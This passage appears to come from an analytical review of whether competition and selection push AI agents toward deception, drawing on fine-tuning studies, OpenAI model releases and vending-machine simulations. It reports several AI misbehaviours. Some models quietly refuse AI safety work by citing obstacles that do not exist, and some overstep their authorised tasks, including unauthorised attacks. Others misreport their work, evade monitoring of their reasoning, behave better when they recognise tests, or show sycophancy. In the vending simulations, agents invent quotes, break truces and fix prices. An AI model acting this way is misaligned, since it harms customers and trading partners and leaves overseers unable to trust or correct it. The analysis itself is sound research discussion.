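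El and Zou used two training methods. The first, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. This is like a tournament within training, because the next version of the model resembles the winner. The second, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the 20 audience members thought of both messages.

The retrained models then competed against their original versions on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. These are the results with text feedback:

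| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | Type of harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
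| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the election task and more often encouraged unsafe behaviour on social media. All this happened despite instructions to stay truthful. One retrained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the listing didn't mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the figure in the article was "at least 78".

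The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The percentages are also relative increases from low starting rates. For example, the 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts.

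It is also unclear how much of the harm came from competition. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about nine pitches to about fifteen, but the fine-tuned model won almost exactly half of its contests. The extra misrepresentation did not help the model win, and perhaps any further training would have caused the increase. El and Zou could test this by training another copy on randomly chosen messages, much as Pilgrim and colleagues ran a market without selection.

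El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts. Both misrepresentation and populism rose again, misrepresentation by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The best-supported conclusion is that training on an audience's choices can make sales pitches less honest, though usually only slightly.

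Like the simulated customers, real people tended to prefer the retrained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But the simulated customers saw only the two pitches, so they couldn't catch a false claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more and penalise fabrication. Their experiment resembles a one-time sale to a buyer who can't check the seller's claims. A developer that trained on repeat purchases or refunds might get a more honest model.

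### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked useful. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

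Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up a share r of the total score, the honest answer gets 0.8 − 0.4r and the flattering one gets 0.6 + 0.3r. The flattering answer scores higher once r is above about 29%, so a developer could raise r several times without harm before one more small increase made training favour flattery.

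OpenAI's pre-release tests mostly looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the result clearly went against OpenAI's Model Spec. So a developer can write down the trait it wants and still train the opposite, because users' approval affects both the training and the decision to release.

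OpenAI reversed the update quickly. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. By then, many people had complained that ChatGPT was excessively flattering and even supported delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI has since promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when user tests look good.

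This case supports Boudry and Friederich's view that companies will remove traits people object to. But here the model's users could see the problem themselves. If an update had made purchasing agents better at deceiving suppliers, the suppliers might have taken months to notice.

### Removing a trait from the next model

Restoring an old version of a model is easier than training a fault out of a new one. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attempt with the safety organisation Apollo Research to stop models from withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task. OpenAI and Apollo trained the models to read and reason about rules against this behaviour before acting. The rate of the behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Some rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI warns that the models may have behaved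 better because they recognised the tests.

Later models didn't steadily improve. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its users' intentions more often than its predecessor. In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, it did something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as inventing research results. OpenAI said this happened because the model pushed too hard to finish tasks and read instructions too loosely.

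The next model, GPT-6 Astra, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in one test and worse in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested the models in simulated cybersecurity work. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes used fake identities to deceive developers.

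The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, so the 29.2% doesn't describe the product customers use. Still, the two results suggest that OpenAI may have corrected the behavior it was looking for but not similar behavior elsewhere. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

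Safety training may have introduced a new fault. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes avoided work on AI safety research without telling the researchers, and cited obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI suspects it accidentally rewarded this behaviour while training the model to handle sensitive topics safely. The company found one automatic grader that scored hidden refusals higher than open ones.

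### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

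The same model was better at finishing its work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Customers want agents that don't give up, but training for persistence may also produce agents that ignore limits, because the two traits may be linked, as short answers and mistakes were in Pilgrim and colleagues' market.

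OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to find the cause of the problems, then retrain the model with rewards for correct behaviour. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. According to the system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model does about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

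OpenAI gave up its planned release of GPT-6.1 because of how the model behaved, which is good evidence that developers sometimes correct a model before customers can choose it. But the replacement didn't clearly improve on GPT-6, the last model OpenAI had released, and it was worse in one respect related to honest reporting. It may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, which the published comparison doesn't include.

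### When competition acts on the developer

A developer that delays a model to fix it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped this pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

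This condition makes a developer least likely to pause when pausing would set it back the most. If two leading developers both followed it, neither would pause while neither was far ahead, even if both knew that their models had the same fault. The change supports Hendrycks's claim that rivalry weakens safety measures, but it isn't evidence that any Claude model became more exploitative, because a company can drop a promise to pause and still correct its models.

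OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 shows that rivalry doesn't always prevent a delay. But this one lasted only weeks, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 in the meantime. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also called for the whole industry to slow down, which would make sense if each believed that slowing down alone would hurt it too much.

### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update because the model ran on computers the company controlled. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute noted that OpenAI couldn't have rolled the update back if the model had been open, since a developer can't take back weights that others have downloaded.

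El and Zou retrained the open-weight Qwen and Llama models by adjusting only a small set of added weights in a single pass through the data. When they tried to retrain GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI blocked the election task. They found no comparable restrictions on training for sales or social media engagement, so a developer's control over a closed model limits retraining only where the developer has a rule and enforces it.

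Inheritance among open-weight models can work much as it does in a tournament. A firm with a profitable agent can keep the same weights indefinitely and pass exact copies to others. If the developer publishes a version that corrects a fault, and a tenth of the remaining users switch to it each month, 28% will still be using the old version after a year. The users who earn most from the fault have the least reason to switch.

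A firm can also keep old weights because the new version is worse. If a developer's next model lies more, users of a closed model may have to accept the change once the developer withdraws the old version, but users of an open model can keep the old one. Open weights therefore preserve good traits as well as bad ones, and they shift some control over which traits spread from the developer to users.

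### Whether a few developers are safer than many

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophantic update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. One training mistake reached a huge number of people within two days, and OpenAI removed it almost as quickly with a single decision. With hundreds of developers, each mistake would affect fewer people, but a regulator would have to find and correct many more of them.

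Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of releasing a model that exploits trading partners. If one company supplies every agent, there is a 90% chance that no agents have this fault and a 10% chance that all of them do. With ten equally large and independent developers, the average share of faulty agents is still 10%. All ten developers are extremely unlikely to release a faulty model, but the chance that at least one does rises to 65%.

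Whether the fault spreads depends on how users respond. If exploitation loses money, users will leave the faulty model, and they can switch to another developer's. If exploitation makes money, users may move to the faulty model, and its small initial share could grow. Other developers would then have a commercial reason to copy the fault. In that case, having more developers would mean more chances for a profitable but harmful trait to appear, and it would need to appear only once to spread.

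Real developers aren't fully independent. Many train on similar text and want the approval of similar users, so several could make the same mistake at about the same time. A market with ten developers may therefore have much less variety than it would if they were independent.

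## What agents do when they compete in simulated markets

Even if one developer supplied every agent, a market could select among them, because the firms using its model would write different prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues simulated such a market with 20 agents that all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents sold answers to arithmetic problems, and within 25 rounds they became much more or much less accurate, depending on what the market charged for.

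### A market for arithmetic

In each round, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer also cost 500 units. In the other, errors cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token they wrote (a short piece of text, often part of a word).

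An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. Pilgrim and colleagues then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude reword its prompt and gave the new prompt to a new agent. The neutral condition was the control described earlier, in which chance alone decided which agents left and which ones left copies. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition:

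| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Where errors cost money, an agent with accuracy a gained on average

100 − 500(1 − a) = 500a − 400

units a round, so it needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. At the starting accuracy of 37%, it lost 215 units a round, and three wrong answers in a row would bankrupt a new agent. Where tokens cost money, an agent broke even at 100 tokens. The average agent still wrote 160 in the last round and lost 60 units, so this market mostly favoured agents that lost money more slowly.

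Accuracy also rose without selection, so rewording may explain part of the rise to 94%. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection, because rewording seems to have raised accuracy.

### Harm without a selfish agent

Accuracy fell in the token market because Claude multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, and writing uses tokens. Nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers. Accuracy and length had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral condition, so the correlation comes from the model and not from the market. Biologists call these correlated traits, and selection on one also changes the other.

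Late prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the other market included "Double-check your calculations". In eight of the ten token-market runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral condition.

The agents didn't need to be selfish for this to happen. They didn't know the payment rule, had no memory of earlier rounds, and never learned whether they had been right. The model that reworded the prompts didn't know the rule either. The result suggests that bad treatment of trading partners could spread by accident, though nobody has yet tested this. If prompts that tell an agent to close deals quickly also make it careless about the truth, firms that copy their cheapest agents might end up with dishonest ones.

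Agents in the token market were paid even for wrong answers, which real customers often wouldn't pay for. But paying only for correct answers would not have been enough to reverse the result. Suppose buyers had paid a price P for each correct answer, and agents had still paid for tokens. The accurate agents from the first market would have averaged 0.94P − 443 a round, and the terse agents from the second 0.10P − 160. The accurate agents do better only if P is above about 337, more than three times what the market paid. Where a correct answer is worth less than that, selection could still favour agents that are usually wrong.

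The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted some settings in a pilot. It therefore shows that selection can have this effect, but not how often it would. The agents also never traded with each other, so they had no opportunity to cheat a trading partner.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents competed for a client's contract in one of 50 scenarios. In one scenario, the client wanted an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder could build it for $3,500 but needed 21 days, while the other could build it in 10 days but needed at least $6,500. Neither could honestly offer what the client wanted. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said and so could be deceived. It also played an auditor, who compared the bidders' claims with the facts.

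Ying and colleagues tested six models as bidders, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. After a session, a bidder learned the result, reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions. Agents changed only through these individual revisions, since there was no population in which some multiplied and others disappeared. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the average share of turns with a false claim rose from 48% to 63% after one revision, and the average win rate rose from 6% to 37%.

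The win rates are hard to interpret. The client had to choose one of two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%. But in sessions where each bidder made a single proposal, first bidders won 6% of the time on average and second bidders 2%. Ying and colleagues don't explain what happened in the remaining sessions. The win rates from before the revision match these single-proposal figures. In debates with several turns, first bidders that had never revised anything won 36% of the time. If the revised bidders also had several turns, the longer format alone could explain the improvement.

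The measures of deception have a similar problem. If each bidder speaks only once in the single-proposal setting, the share of sessions with a false claim must equal the share of turns with one, but the figures for Alibaba's Qwen model are 88% and 52%. The most secure finding is that, before any revision of the bidders, every model made false claims in at least 84% of sessions, although its instructions didn't mention deception. Two human experts mostly agreed with the auditor about which turns were deceptive. So the models didn't need to evolve to lie, at least when an honest bid was likely to fail.

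Ying and colleagues also told some agents to win without lying. Gemini then won every contract in a smaller test. But under this guidance, Gemini and Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still averaged more than five false claims a session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance. The test therefore doesn't measure how well honest bidders would do, and Gemini's wins don't contradict the paper's conclusion that deception wins.

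The paper calls deception "an evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once nearly everyone uses it. Testing that claim would require putting a few honest bidders into a population of deceivers and making bidders face the consequences of their promises. At a price of $5,000, the slower bidder makes $1,500 by promising to finish in 14 days, but would lose money if the client could recover more than that for the week's delay. In the experiment the client never found out, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that they left out long-term reputation. The set-up resembles that of *Moloch's Bargain*, where buyers also couldn't check a sales pitch.

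### Vending machines at the same location

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, runs much longer simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, one model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a simulated year to make money. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can make deals with each other.

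Agents can lose money by trusting suppliers. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before it had the details of its order, then found that the supplier had gone out of business. The model also paid $2.40 a can for soda.

The most widely reported Arena games took place in July 2026 between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It noted that price fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing products among the sellers.

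TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi's prices. Opus 5 also became a wholesaler without being told to, and offered other operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

### Whether this conduct made money

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists Opus 5's balance of $11,182 among the results of the solo test, where Opus 5 had no competitors to exploit, so the figure doesn't show that ruthlessness toward competitors is profitable. Two newer OpenAI models have since beaten that balance. GPT-5.6 Sol won the July Arena games, and Opus 5 came second.

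Andon Labs has run the Arena with other models too. In June, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only agent to initiate price collusion. The table compares three sets of games from 2026, with TechFeed's approximate balances for July:

| Games | Result | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Only Fable 5 initiated price collusion |
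| July | GPT-5.6 Sol $7,400; Opus 5 $7,000; Kimi K3 $3,200 | Broken truces: GPT-5.6 Sol 2, Opus 5 11, Kimi K3 1 |
| September | GPT-6 Sol $10,530; Opus 5.5 $8,094; Grok 4.7 $7,930 | No collusion, but all three deceived suppliers |

The agent that broke the most truces in July came second and the one that broke the fewest came last, so the results favour neither breaking truces nor keeping them. The September games can't show whether dishonesty helps an agent win, because they had no honest competitor. GPT-6 Sol, which won three of those four games, kept goods it hadn't paid for.

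Some of the misconduct could hardly have affected the results. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, about $1.42 a game. Paying a hundred times as much would have cost it about 2% of its final balance.

Results from successive Claude models are also mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 in the solo test, also less than its predecessor, even though it invented price histories to deceive suppliers. New versions differ in skill as well as honesty, so when a more honest model earns less, its honesty may not be the cause.

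### What the Arena leaves out

The Arena lacks two of the four features missing from basic tournaments, retraining and effective oversight by principals. TechRepublic warns that an agent with a hard target and a weak way to escalate problems may learn that complaints change nothing. A real owner might step in over a broken agreement or a refused refund, but only if somebody reads the messages.

The Arena partly includes the other two features. Customers have some freedom to leave because they can buy from another machine. The agents deal with the same competitors all year and can react to a broken truce, but a model's record doesn't carry over to the next game. No one copies the winner either. The final balance measures how well an agent did under these rules. Whether such agents would spread depends on what an owner would do with that information.

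Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as the company's most aligned yet on an automated behavioural audit. This needn't contradict the Arena results, because a model could treat its user well and still deceive the user's trading partners. The audit's headings include misleading users and cooperating with misuse, but none is specifically about suppliers or competitors.

The models may also have treated the Arena as a game. TechFeed reports that Andon Labs' Lukas Petersson doesn't find this reassuring, because nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. The instructions also matter, since Andon Labs told its agents to maximise profits, and a similar sentence made several cooperative models defect in Pal and colleagues' experiment.

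### When cooperation harms customers

In an earlier Arena run, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to coordinate prices, and the price of bottled water rose to $3, according to Futurism. The sellers cooperated successfully with each other, but they did so as a cartel that made customers pay more.

The earlier example of two firms competing on price shows how large the conflict can be. Both firms charge 3 when they compete, and both would earn more if they agreed to charge 6. But a firm whose rival charges 6 does best by charging 4.

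| Sellers' conduct | Profits | Total units sold | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 36, 36 | 12 | 6.00 |
| One breaks it | 48, 12 | 14 | 4.29 |
| Both compete | 27, 27 | 18 | 3.00 |

For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Under grim trigger, the threat of permanent competition can keep the cartel together if the chance of another round is above (48 − 36)/(48 − 27), or about 0.57. The agent that breaks the agreement exploits its partner but saves customers money.

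The number of broken truces is therefore a poor measure of harm. Kimi K3 suffered when Opus 5 secretly abandoned their agreement, but customers probably paid less, at least in the short run. A seller that drives its competitors out of business can raise prices later. The invented quotes and refused refunds are better evidence of harm to people other than the sellers. US law prohibits the price-fixing agreement itself, so breaking it afterwards is no defence.

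Long relationships and reliable records can therefore support cartels as well as honest trade. One of the four games in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment was about pricing, so the nearly full cooperation they calculated after selection includes sellers keeping prices high. Tournaments don't reveal this problem because they score only the players, and an ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no customers.

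### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can reach high prices without exchanging messages. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two GPT-5.2 agents sell competing products for 30 periods. Each agent saw its own sales, costs and profits, but only the price of the other product. Even without extra guidance, the agents charged more than the competitive equilibrium price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone.

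Tian then had another language model study the results and write advice for both sellers. The advice could contain only general principles, so that it wouldn't carry secret signals. After three rounds of revision, it told sellers to follow competitors' price rises while keeping a steady discount, to avoid charging exactly the same price and to stop experimenting once they had found a profitable range. Prices became more stable, and similar behaviour appeared in four markets that the advice-writing model had not seen.

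The revised advice didn't significantly increase total profit, but each seller came closer to the profit it would have made if one owner had set both prices (p = 0.03). If Tian compared all three revised versions with the original, a standard correction for three tests would raise that p-value to about 0.09. So the evidence that these agents charge high prices is stronger than the evidence that better prompts help them do it.

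Sharing the advice may have mattered more than its content. The model that wrote it was trying to raise the sellers' combined profit, which a firm advising only one of them would have no reason to do. But competitors could also gradually end up with the same instructions if firms copy the prompts of whoever earns most. Selection could then make prices easier to coordinate even if nobody intends it.

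Pricing software raised this concern before language models could run a business. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software had become widely available by 2017. They had detailed price data but no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as much more frequent price changes. They used decisions made at the brand's headquarters to separate the software's effect from the reasons a station might adopt it.

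Stations with no local competitor didn't raise their margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did. This suggests the software weakened competition, since better demand forecasts should also have helped stations with no competitor. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted it, which fits the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other. The evidence is indirect, because Assad and colleagues could observe neither the programs nor any agreements between the stations' owners.

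The study is useful because it covers real firms and real customers over several years. It isn't evidence about language models, which can write to each other and understand what a cartel is. But it suggests that a short market simulation may miss an effect, since a study that ended a few months after adoption would probably have found no rise in margins.

### Data from real businesses

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) provides field data on language-model agents from seven real vending machines, covering six models and more than 500 users. Sales came to just over $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine. Andon Labs monitored the agents for misconduct such as deception and scamming customers. Because there were about as many models as machines, it would be hard to separate the effect of a model from that of a machine's location.

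Futurism describes another real test, in which Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* let one Claude agent run a vending kiosk in the newspaper's offices while another acted as chief executive. The kiosk agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business lost its money. Project Deal also involved real goods, but the buyers and sellers were colleagues and the market ran only as an experiment.

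Anthropic has also monitored how its own staff use Opus 5. According to the system card, the model tried to get around safety or network restrictions, or to gain improper access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean almost 100 cases in a million. These attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task, which is also a plausible reason for an agent to deceive a supplier. However, internal use by staff doesn't involve the same temptations as trading.

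Data of this kind can reveal misconduct, but a study of selection would also have to track the firms using the agents. It would need to record how each agent treated its trading partners, how much of that treatment the firm could see, and whether the firm later kept the agent, changed its prompt or replaced it. Without the last two records, a researcher could find that deceptive agents earned more and still not know whether they were becoming more common.
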